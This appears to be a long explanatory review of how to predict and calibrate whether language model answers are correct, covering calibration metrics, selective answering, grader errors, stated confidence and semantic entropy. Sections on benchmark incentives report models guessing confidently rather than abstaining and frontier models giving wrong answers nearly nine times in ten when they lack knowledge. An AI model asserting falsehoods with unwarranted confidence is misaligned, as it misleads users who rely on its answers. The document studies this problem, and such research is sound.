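# Predicting and calibrating whether language model answers are correct across tasks

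## What does it mean to predict whether an answer is correct?

Large language models write right and wrong answers with the same fluency, so the wording gives a reader little help in telling them apart. Correctness prediction means estimating the probability, from 0 to 1, that a particular answer is right. If the estimate is trustworthy, a person or a program can use it to act on some answers, check others and discard the rest.

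A target model receives a question and gives an answer. A grader marks the answer 1 for right or 0 for wrong, usually by comparing it with a reference answer. A correctness predictor outputs the probability that the answer is right without seeing the mark. This probability is its confidence in the answer. The predictor may be the target model itself, a second language model, or a small statistical model fitted to a graded record, which is a stored set of questions and past answers with their marks. Researchers disagree about whether the target model has an advantage in predicting its own correctness. It may have some special access to whether its answers are right, or a good record of past successes and failures may be all a predictor needs.

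A confidence of 0.8 means that about 80% of all the answers given that confidence should be right. A single answer can't confirm or refute the number, because it is either right or wrong. Every measure of a predictor therefore depends on a collection of answers, and the researcher's choice of collection matters a good deal.

### What the predictor has to work with

Some predictors, usually called assessors, work from the question alone, before the target model has answered. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for pairs of a language model and an assessor, and it bars assessors from using the model's outputs. Working in advance saves computation on questions where the model will predictably fail, and it prevents a persuasive wrong answer from misleading the assessor. But the assessor can't examine the answer itself. A predictor that works afterwards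 can detect that the answer contradicts itself, or that it names a city where a year was needed.

Access to the target model varies too. Outsiders often get only text through a chat interface. Some interfaces also provide token probabilities, which the model computes for the possible next tokens at each step. People who have the model's weights, its learned parameters, can also read its internal activations, the numbers passed between the network's layers. The term "black box" is ambiguous here. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, count token probabilities as black-box access because repeated sampling can approximate them. Any level of access can be combined with predictions made before or after the answer. For example, an assessor in PredictaBoard may read the activations that a question produces, as long as it does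 not use the answer.

### How new is the test?

A predictor that someone has fitted to past answers can meet novelty in four steps.

- **A new question** comes from the same source as the record. PredictaBoard's basic test is of this kind: it splits the 11,383 questions of MMLU-Pro, a multi-subject exam, at random into a part for fitting and a part for testing.
- **A new subject** is one that the record hardly covers. The training data of Kapoor and colleagues held almost no social science, and they tested their predictors there anyway.
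- **A new dataset** can change the subject, the format and the difficulty all at once. PredictaBoard fits assessors on MMLU-Pro and then tries them on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 5,761 reasoning problems.
- **A new model** gives different answers to the same questions, so a question that the record marks as a failure may now be a success.

"New task" covers both a new subject and a new dataset. Suppose a target model is right on 70% of the questions in some record, and a predictor learns only to output 0.7 every time. Its confidence will match the observed accuracy almost perfectly on new questions from the same source, but it will be 0.3 too high on average on a dataset where the model is right 40% of the time. A good result on new questions from the same source therefore doesn't show whether the predictor has learned anything that carries over to a new task.

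### Calibration and discrimination

Let $p_i$ be the confidence in answer $i$, let $y_i$ be its mark (1 or 0), and let $n$ be the number of answers.

Calibration is agreement between confidence and observed accuracy. The most common measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, one sorts the answers into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

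$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Zero is best.

Discrimination is the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. Its standard measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. That curve plots the share of right answers above a threshold against the share of wrong answers above it, as the threshold moves. The area has a simpler reading, which Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, spell out: it is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. With $n_1$ right answers and $n_0$ wrong ones, and a tie counting one half,

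$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_1 n_0}\sum_{i:\,y_i=1}\;\sum_{j:\,y_j=0}\Bigl(\mathbf{1}[p_i>p_j] + \tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}[p_i=p_j]\Bigr)$$

Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, and again zero is best:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

Suppose three predictors score the same ten answers, seven of which are right. Predictor A gives every answer 0.7. Predictor B gives the right ones 0.9 and the wrong ones 0.5. Predictor C gives the right ones 0.2 and the wrong ones 0.1.

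| Predictor | Right answers get | Wrong answers get | ECE | AUROC | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.21 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.22 | 1 | 0.082 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.59 | 1 | 0.451 |

A has a perfect ECE because its average confidence and accuracy are both 0.7, but it is useless for choosing between answers because all 21 pairs of a right and a wrong answer are ties. B gives the right answer higher confidence in every pair, but it is miscalibrated. Its seven answers at 0.9 are all right, a gap of 0.1, and its three answers at 0.5 are all wrong, a gap of 0.5, so its ECE is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.22. C orders the answers as well as B, but its confidence values are far off. B and C have the same AUROC because, as Pacchiardi and colleagues note, any transformation that keeps the order leaves AUROC unchanged.

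Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor ordering. Recalibration, which uses graded examples to adjust the scores, could move B's 0.9 up to 1 and its 0.5 down to 0, and it works on C too. It can't help A, because A gives every answer the same score. But recalibration needs graded examples from the same task, and a new task may have none. Until they exist, nobody should act on C's probabilities, even though they order the answers perfectly.

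The Brier score responds to both properties. When all the answers in a bin share one confidence value, it splits exactly into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\bigl(\mathrm{conf}(B_m)-\mathrm{acc}(B_m)\bigr)^2 + \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\mathrm{acc}(B_m)\bigl(1-\mathrm{acc}(B_m)\bigr)$$

The first part is miscalibration, and the second is what remains because right and wrong answers share the same confidence. A's 0.21 comes entirely from the second part and B's 0.082 entirely from the first, so we can't tell from the total alone what is wrong with a predictor.

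Brier scores are also hard to compare across target models. A predictor that always outputs the model's average accuracy $q$ has a Brier score of $q(1-q)$, which is 0.21 for a model that is right 70% of the time and 0.0475 for one that is right 95% of the time. A score of 0.05 would be excellent for the first model but worse than this constant predictor for the second. PredictaBoard therefore also reports Winkler's score, which rescales the Brier score so that the constant predictor gets 0, a perfect predictor gets 1, and anything worse than the constant predictor gets a negative score.

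### Why ECE depends on the bins

ECE depends on how answers are grouped into bins, which its formula does not specify. If all ten of B's answers go into a single bin, average confidence is 0.78 and accuracy is 0.7, so the ECE drops from 0.22 to 0.08. It drops because B's underconfidence on right answers partly cancels its overconfidence on wrong ones. *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (2019) warns that too few bins can hide error in this way. Using more bins leaves fewer answers in each, which makes the accuracy within a bin noisier.

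That noise does not average out, because ECE takes absolute values, so a bin that looks too accurate by luck cannot offset one that looks too inaccurate. If a perfectly calibrated predictor assigns 0.7 to the ten answers in a bin, chance alone produces an average gap of about 0.11 between their observed accuracy and 0.7. Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, found that binned ECE can be large even for a model with no calibration error. They proposed choosing the number of bins automatically. According to *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026), the method uses as many bins as possible while accuracy still rises from each bin to the next.

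The problem is worse when language models state their confidence in words, because they mostly give a few round numbers. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for a confidence from 0 to 100, and found that each model's three most frequent values made up 78% to 92% of its replies. Most bins are then empty, and a small shift in a boundary moves many answers from one bin to another. For the same GPT-5.2 answers and stated confidences on the exam questions of MMLU, the ECE was 0.082 with ten bins of equal width, 0.095 with fifteen, 0.102 with twenty, and 0.051 with ten bins holding equal numbers of answers. A difference of a few hundredths between two papers may therefore be due only to binning.

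ECE has two other limitations. It does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, as *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2024) points out. When the target model is good, a predictor can also get a low ECE by always giving high confidence, as *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) observes. If a model is right 95% of the time, a predictor that always outputs 0.97 has an ECE of 0.02 but identifies none of the errors.

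### Answering only when it pays

A confidence score is mostly used to decide whether to pass an answer on or withhold it. Selective answering means setting a threshold and keeping only the answers whose confidence is above it. Coverage is the share of answers kept, and selective risk is the error rate among them.

The accuracy-rejection curve shows the trade-off at every threshold by plotting the accuracy of the remaining answers against the share rejected. In the ten-answer example, both curves start at 0.7, the accuracy with nothing rejected. B's curve reaches 1 once the three answers at 0.5 are rejected. No threshold separates A's answers, and if they are rejected at random, the expected accuracy stays at 0.7. The curve also gives the share of answers that can be accepted at a chosen error tolerance. If a user tolerates at most 20% errors, that share is 70% for B and zero for A. Pacchiardi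 and colleagues call this share the predictably valid region. They prefer it to a measure of the predictor alone because a model that always fails is perfectly predictable and would rank first on such a measure.

Plotting selective risk against coverage shows the same information upside down. The area under that curve, AURC, is a common summary, and lower is better. To calculate it, *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) ranks the answers from most to least confident, finds the error rate among the first one, the first two and so on, and averages these rates. For B, the first seven rates are 0 and the last three are 1/8, 2/9 and 3/10, so the AURC is about 0.065. A random order has an expected AURC of 0.3.

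Where should the threshold go? Suppose a right answer brings a benefit $b$, a wrong one costs $c$, and abstaining brings zero. If the probability of being right is $p$, answering has an expected value of

$$p\,b-(1-p)\,c$$

This is positive when $p(b+c) > c$, so one should answer only if

$$p > \frac{c}{b+c}$$

If a wrong answer loses as much as a right answer gains, the threshold is 0.5. If it loses three times as much, the threshold is 0.75, and if it loses nine times as much, the threshold is 0.9. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, traces the rule to work by C. K. Chow in 1970. Other versions only change the scale. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) awards $1-\tau$ for a right answer and $-\tau$ for a wrong one, so the expected value of answering is $p-\tau$ and the threshold is $\tau$.

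In the example with $b=1$ and $c=3$, B passes its seven answers at 0.9 and scores 7. A abstains on everything and scores 0, which is sensible given how little information it has, since answering every question would score 7 − 9 = −2. C also abstains on everything and scores 0, but its ordering is perfect, so its whole loss comes from miscalibration. B's miscalibration lowers its score when the penalty for errors is small. At $c=0.5$ the threshold is one third, so B also passes its three wrong answers and scores 5.5 instead of a possible 7.

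For one fixed threshold, a predictor only needs to place each answer on the correct side. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a threshold of 0.8, where it doesn't matter whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96. In practice, the stakes vary from question to question, so calibration matters across the whole range. Abstaining may also carry a penalty. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sets the benefit of a right answer at 1, the penalty for an error on question $i$ at $L_i$, and the penalty for a needless refusal at $C_R$. The same derivation then gives a threshold of $(L_i-C_R)/(1+L_i)$. With $L_i=8$ and $C_R=2$, one should answer when the probability of being correct is at least two thirds, compared with eight ninths if refusals carried no penalty.

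Ordinary benchmarks set $c$ to zero. They award a point for a right answer and nothing for either an error or an "I don't know", so the threshold is zero and guessing always pays. Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this habit of scoring rewards confident falsehoods; a version of the work appeared in Nature as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). They propose putting a threshold $t$ into the instructions, with a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ points for an error, which makes $t$ exactly the break-even probability. (Their text gives the penalty at 0.75 as 2; the formula gives 3.)

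A model may not follow the rule when it is put in the prompt. Moon tested 12 versions of small open models on short factual questions. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 0.75. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points, so the models were responding to the wording and hardly at all to the number. If a program applies the threshold outside the model, raising it never lets more answers through, but the results still depend on the quality of the probabilities. When Moon recalibrated the probabilities on one trivia dataset and applied the recalibration to another, the external threshold at 0.75 scored worse than the prompt with the extra line.

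### When the grade itself is wrong

All these measures treat the mark $y_i$ as the truth, which is mostly safe for multiple-choice questions. Free-form answers require a judgment about whether, for example, "NYC" matches "New York City", and at scale another language model usually makes it. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which the grading model receives the question, the answer and the reference, and decides only whether the answer matches the reference.

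Grading with a language model works better than matching strings. Kapoor and colleagues compared three automatic graders with human graders on five subjects. Searching the answer for the reference text gave accuracy estimates that differed from the human estimates by 16.8 percentage points on average, compared with 8.7 for GPT-3.5 and 4.5 for GPT-4. On philosophy, however, GPT-4 was off by 14.5 points and GPT-3.5 by only 2.3. Newer graders do better. On a random sample of 240 replies, Moon's grading model agreed with hand-checked labels 97.1% of the time, compared with 83.8% for a rule-based grader.

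A grader can estimate a model's accuracy well even when it mismarks many answers, because its errors can cancel. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a grader by its sensitivity, the share of right answers that it marks right, and its specificity, the share of wrong answers that it marks wrong. Suppose a target model has a true accuracy of 70%, and the grader has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8. The grader reports an accuracy of 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69, which is close to the true value, but 13% of its marks are wrong. All of these errors affect the evaluation of a correctness predictor, because its predictions are compared with the marks on individual answers. If the errors fall at random, the AUROC of a predictor like B, which separates right answers from wrong ones, drops from 1 to 0.84, while the AUROC of a predictor that guesses stays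 at 0.5. Noise in the marks therefore shrinks the measured gap between good and bad predictors.

Real grading errors are not random, and they can reverse a ranking of confidence measures. Ilia and Aziz had people mark four small models' answers to trivia questions, then ranked seven ways of measuring confidence by AUROC, first using the human marks and then using marks from automatic graders. For one model, Qwen 7B on TriviaQA, graders that agreed poorly with the humans gave the method that was best by the human marks an average rank of 6.3 out of seven, and the worst method 1.3. In another case, even graders that agreed well with the humans lowered the best method's AUROC of 0.92 by 0.11. The samples were small, about 100 answers for each pairing of model and dataset. Ilia and Aziz also surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text and found that 91% graded answers automatically, and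 only 23% of those checked the grading method against people.

Santilli and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, trace part of the distortion to biases about answer length that graders and confidence measures share. If a grader tends to mark long answers wrong and a confidence measure tends to give them low scores, the two agree because of length, not correctness, and the measure looks better than it is. They recommend model graders over text-overlap scores, but warn that using the same model as the grader and as part of the predictor can inflate the result in the same way.

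Statistical methods can correct for a grader's errors when its sensitivity and specificity are known. But Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that a grader's error rates can differ between target models. A correction that assumes they are the same can favour the wrong model with high apparent confidence, and it reversed the comparison in a case study on MMLU-Pro.

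## What do a model's token probabilities and stated confidence tell us?

The target model itself is the easiest correctness predictor to use, because it needs no record of graded answers and no second model. One can read the probability it assigned to its chosen option, ask it whether its answer is true and read the probability of "true", or ask it to state its confidence as a percentage.

### The probability of the chosen option

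A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a score $z_k$ for every possible next token $k$ and converts the scores to probabilities. If a question has options labelled A to D, the whole answer is a single token, so one step is enough. One keeps the scores of the four letters and rescales them:

$$p(k)=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j\in\{A,B,C,D\}}e^{z_j}}$$

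The confidence is the largest of the four values. Suppose A has a probability of 0.60, the other three letters total 0.30, and tokens that aren't option letters make up the remaining 0.10. The model then picks A with a confidence of 0.60/0.90, or about 0.67.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested this signal on four Anthropic models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters, trained only to predict text. The questions came from BIG Bench, a large collection of varied tasks, and from MMLU and three other sets. When the prompt listed the options with letters, the largest models' probabilities closely matched their accuracy, even on TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. Calibration generally improved with model size, and also improved when the prompt included a few solved examples.

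The results depended heavily on the answer format. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell, and even the largest model chose the new option too rarely. Option probabilities show how concrete candidates compare with each other, and a model can compare candidates well without being able to judge a single one in isolation.

### Why the probability of a whole sentence misleads

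For a free-form answer of $n$ tokens $w_1,\dots,w_n$ to a question $x$, the model's probability is a product:

$$p(w_1\dots w_n\mid x)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(w_i\mid x,w_1\dots w_{i-1})$$

An answer's probability is the product of its token probabilities, each of which is at most 1, so longer answers tend to get lower values. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a one-token answer gets 0.9, a ten-token answer 0.35 and a forty-token answer about 0.015, even if all three state the same fact.

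Different phrasings also divide the probability between them. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, give the example of "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris". A model that always answers Paris, but splits its replies 50/30/20 between these wordings, gives none of them more than 0.5. Taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities removes most of the length effect, but the result is no longer the probability of any event, and it still depends on the wording. The quantity one wants is the total probability of all the replies with the same meaning:

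$$P(m\mid x)=\sum_{s\,:\,B(s)=m}p(s\mid x)$$

Here $B$ maps each reply $s$ to its meaning. Researchers estimate the sum by sampling replies, because they cannot list every possible phrasing.

### P(True)

P(True) avoids the problem by turning a free-form answer into a question with two options. The model first answers as usual. It is then shown the question and its proposed answer, and asked whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False. The predictor uses the probability of (A), so the wording and length of the original answer no longer affect the calculation directly.

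Kadavath and colleagues first tried this on answers written by people, pairing the correct option of each BIG Bench question with a random wrong one. The 52-billion-parameter model was well calibrated except near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident. They then had the models judge their own answers to trivia questions, arithmetic, school mathematics problems, programming tasks and passages with a missing last word, which was harder. Without solved examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. With twenty examples it was reasonably calibrated, although the examples improved discrimination less. Answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were right much more often than answers overall, and the difference grew with model size.

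One reason for the difficulty is that a model's own mistakes are, by construction, answers it found plausible. Kadavath and colleagues found that models of every size could judge a small model's answers more easily than a large model's. (They also trained models to predict from the question alone whether they would know the answer, a quantity they call P(IK).)

The good calibration results depend on the solved examples, which the researchers drew at random from the test set they were evaluating. These examples amount to a small set of graded answers from the same task. For a new task with no graded answers, the relevant result is the one without examples, where P(True) did poorly.

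### A percentage in words

Measuring a model's stated confidence requires only a text interface. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) prompts models to answer each multiple-choice question with a letter and a whole-number confidence from 0 to 100. The prompt defines 100 as complete certainty, 50 as a coin flip and 25 as a random guess among four options.

A model's stated confidence is generated text like the rest of its reply, and nothing in how it is generated makes "80" correspond to an 80% success rate. Dai and Wang found that models mostly repeat a few round values, so the number is also coarse. If token probabilities are available, we can average the numbers the model might have written, weighted by their probabilities. For example, a probability of 0.6 on "80" and 0.4 on "90" gives 84. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence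 Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklë (2026) found that a similar weighting raised the area under the accuracy-rejection curve by 2.3 points over the plain stated number on classification tasks, without extra inference.

How one asks for confidence also matters. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) found that asking for confidence in the top few candidate answers can meaningfully improve reliability. It is less clear how sensitive the scores are to small changes in wording. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (January 2026) reported that even for confidence methods with good calibration or discrimination, scores often shifted when the prompt changed or failed to shift when the answer changed. In the later workshop version, they found most methods robust to prompt changes and emphasized the failure to respond to changed answers. That failure seems to me more serious for a correctness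 predictor.

A score that stays the same when the answer changes measures, at best, how hard the question is. For longer answers, *Benchmarking Uncertainty Calibration in Large Language Model Long-Form Question Answering* (2026) found that stated confidence was systematically biased and poorly correlated with correctness.

### What preference training does to calibration

Developers build a chat model by pretraining a base model to predict text, then post-training it to act as an assistant. Post-training often uses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards replies that people prefer. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the probabilities the model gives to answer options with its accuracy on part of MMLU, before and after post-training. The base model's probabilities closely match its accuracy, but the post-trained model's differ from it significantly.

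We have good reason to expect pretraining to produce calibrated models, because miscalibration increases the training loss. This loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual text. Suppose a model gives its top answers a probability of 70%, but they are right only 60% of the time. If we treat everything else as a single alternative, the average loss is −0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3 = 0.696, and lowering the confidence to 60% reduces it to 0.673. Nakkiran and colleagues conjecture that pretraining removes such easy reductions in loss whenever the model can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give a particular answer. They prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no such reductions remain, but support the other steps of their argument only with weaker proofs and experiments.

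Reinforcement learning optimizes a different quantity from pretraining, so it removes the pressure toward calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four datasets, estimating confidence from sampled replies. Base models were reliably calibrated when they answered with a word or a sentence, but not when they reasoned step by step first. Instruction-tuned models were not reliably calibrated in any reply style.

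The damage may be partly reversible. When Kadavath and colleagues tested models after RLHF, the option probabilities looked badly miscalibrated, but dividing every score $z_k$ by a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed them on three evaluations. That temperature turns probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 into about 0.68 for the first option and 0.11 for each of the others. Since one temperature worked for all three evaluations, RLHF had mostly exaggerated the models' preferences and kept much of the information in the probabilities. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive training might cause distortions that no temperature can correct.

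The chat format may also contribute to overconfidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports a finding by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026). Instruction-tuned models were significantly more confident in an answer when the conversation presented it as their own than when the user supplied it. The answer is the same in both cases, so the difference in confidence can't reflect its correctness.

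Calibration can improve from one model generation to the next. On practice questions for the US medical licensing exam, *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that answers to which GPT-4 assigned an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time. GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were right only 55% of the time.

### Does grading teach models to guess?

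In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues argue that confident errors originate before post-training. They prove that a calibrated base model must produce some falsehoods. Where facts follow no pattern, as with birthdays, the error rate should be at least about the share of facts that occur exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays occur once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong. The model can make these errors and still be calibrated. If it spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates and picks one, it will nearly always be wrong, but its probability of 1/365 is accurate. It can avoid the error only by declining to answer.

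The second half of the argument is about why post-training doesn't teach models to decline. Ordinary benchmarks give both an error and "I don't know" a zero, so a model that always guesses will outrank an otherwise identical one that admits uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, though possibly less than it gave a fair answer containing a falsehood. Developers use such scores to select data, methods and models, so the process favours guessing.

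The later version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, adds an experiment on 4,326 short factual questions. It reports each model's accuracy and its score when an error costs one point. The difference between the two is the error rate, and whatever remains is abstention:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right when told always to guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
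| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 71% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 50% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 46% |

Claude Opus 4.5 ranks last on accuracy but second with a one-point penalty for errors. Its caution lowered its accuracy by about nine points.

The researchers then added a simple safeguard in which the model answered twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. All four models made fewer errors, but their accuracy also fell, from 49% to 36% for Grok 4. When the prompt stated the scoring rule and the penalty for an error was one point, the safeguard raised every score. Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero at penalties of three and nine points, so they would have scored higher by never answering. They abstained more as the stated penalty rose, unlike the small models in Moon's tests, which hardly responded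 to the threshold.

The experiment shows that accuracy rankings penalize caution, but not that they caused the overconfidence. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes but don't separate the two empirically. DeVilling, as summarized in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026), argues that RLHF is to blame because it rewards fluent assertion whether or not the model has grounds for it. If so, new benchmark rules would leave part of the cause in place. Kalai and colleagues also concede that tests that state a confidence threshold are less realistic, because real users rarely state one.

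The argument also explains guessing better than it explains miscalibration. A model can guess on every question and still state a calibrated 25% confidence in each guess without lowering its accuracy. Accuracy-only grading gives developers no reason to make stated confidence correct, but it gives them no reason to inflate it either. Claude Opus 4.5 also declined to answer a third of the questions, even though its developer faced the same leaderboards as other developers.

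### How well calibrated are the models of 2026?

ConfidenceBench separates the two questions by requiring an answer and scoring the number attached to it. It has 200 private multiple-choice questions in four equal groups: spatial reasoning, exact calculation, recalling a particular word from a well-known book, and facts that a model has no way of knowing, such as the colour of a Madrid kiosk on a certain day. The main measure is the Brier score, which rewards honesty. If the true chance of being right is $p$ and the model states $c$, the expected score is

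$$p(1-c)^2+(1-p)c^2=(c-p)^2+p(1-p)$$

which is lowest at $c=p$. ffrench-Constant and colleagues ran 15 models three times each, and one human volunteer answered the same questions with internet access and a minute for each. The table gives a selection of their results. The last column, calculated from them, rescales each Brier score so that always stating the model's average accuracy gets 0 and perfect prediction gets 1.

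| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Gain over constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.28 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.35 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.096 | 0.145 | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.141 | 0.149 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.00 |
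| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 | −0.03 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | −0.48 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have the same Brier score, but Gemini was right more often, while Claude's stated confidence was more informative. The volunteer's stated confidence was the most informative of all, though the volunteer was less accurate than either model. For the three lowest-ranked models, stated confidence was no more useful than their average accuracy for predicting whether an answer was correct. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did much worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model. Nearly all of Flash-Lite's stated confidences were either near 25% or between 80% and 100%.

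These figures come from a small and deliberately unusual set of English multiple-choice questions, and the human baseline is a single volunteer. On the questions about unknowable facts, the volunteer scored 28%, while the better models stated about 25% confidence but were right far more often than that. ffrench-Constant and colleagues call this underconfidence, but the wrong options may have been too easy to rule out. The newest models tested, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, are no longer the strongest available.

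Other 2026 results are less favourable to the leading models. Wu and colleagues scored stated confidence by how well it supports decisions to answer or abstain at many levels of risk. Larger and more accurate models tended to do better, but even frontier models were prone to severe overconfidence. Models with similar ECE or AURC could differ widely on this score, because a few errors at very high confidence do serious harm when the stakes are high. On AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test by the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy recorded up to April 2026, at 57%, according to the site Live in the Future. But when it didn't know the answer, it gave a wrong one instead of abstaining nearly nine times in ten, a measure the test calls the hallucination rate.

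## What do repeated answers and follow-up questions add?

Asking the target model the same question several times shows how easily it might have given a different answer, which a single answer can't show. The answers can differ because the model normally picks its tokens at random according to their probabilities. One can also ask the model further questions about the answer it gave. Both methods use only the model's text outputs, so they also work for models whose weights are secret.

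### Counting votes

Self-consistency began as a way to get better answers. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sampled 40 chains of reasoning for each problem and took the most common final answer. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, this raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model from 56.5% to 74.4%. Five to ten samples gave most of the gain. The method works because different correct chains of reasoning lead to the same answer, while mistaken ones tend to lead to different answers.

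Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the model's length-adjusted probability for that chain of reasoning. This made almost no difference (74.1%), because the probabilities were nearly equal. Agreement between chains therefore gave information that the probability of any one chain did not. They suggested using this agreement as a measure of uncertainty. For example, if six of ten samples give the same answer, confidence in that answer is 0.6.

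Votes are easy to count when the answers are numbers or option letters, but free-form answers can word the same fact differently.

### Semantic entropy

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, solved this by grouping answers by meaning. Their method has three steps.

1. Sample several answers to the question.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each follows from the other, given the question. A small language model trained to recognize such implications makes the comparison.
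3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group $c$, and compute the entropy over the groups:

$$SE(x)=-\sum_{c}p(c\mid x)\,\ln p(c\mid x)$$

If token probabilities are unavailable, $p(c\mid x)$ can be estimated as the share of samples in the group. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) found that this version works about as well as the one using token probabilities.

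Suppose ten sampled answers, grouped by meaning, fall into groups of 6, 3 and 1. The entropy is −0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.3 ln 0.3 − 0.1 ln 0.1, or about 0.90 nats (the unit for entropy with natural logarithms). Ten answers with different meanings would give the maximum, ln 10 or about 2.30, and ten with the same meaning would give 0. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model asked for the capital of France assigns a probability of 0.5 to "Paris", 0.4 to "It's Paris" and 0.1 to "London". The entropy is 0.94 if all three count as different, but 0.33 if the first two are grouped together.

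Semantic entropy has one value per question, so it can't rank the answers to that question. In the 6–3–1 case it is 0.90 whichever answer we judge, whereas the vote shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The two measures can also rank questions differently. A 5–5 split has lower entropy than a 6–1–1–1–1 split (0.69 versus 1.23), so it looks safer by that measure, even though its top vote share is lower (0.5 versus 0.6). Entropy is not a probability, and converting it into one requires graded answers.

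Suppose all ten samples give the same wrong answer. There is one group with a probability of 1, and the entropy is −1 × ln 1 = 0, the same as for ten identical right answers. Taking more samples won't help if the model keeps repeating the mistake.

### How well has semantic entropy held up?

Kuhn and colleagues tested the method on OPT, an open model with 30 billion parameters. The AUROC was 0.83 on TriviaQA's trivia questions and 0.77 on CoQA, which asks about a given passage. On TriviaQA, the model gave an average of 3.9 distinct answers to questions it got wrong and 1.9 to those it got right.

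Farquhar and colleagues extended the test to 30 combinations of models and datasets, with ten samples per question. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy without grouping and 0.698 for P(True), which was given solved examples. A classifier trained on the model's activations reached 0.687, and did worse when its training data came from a different dataset. Semantic entropy can rank answers without any graded examples, which is an advantage on a new task.

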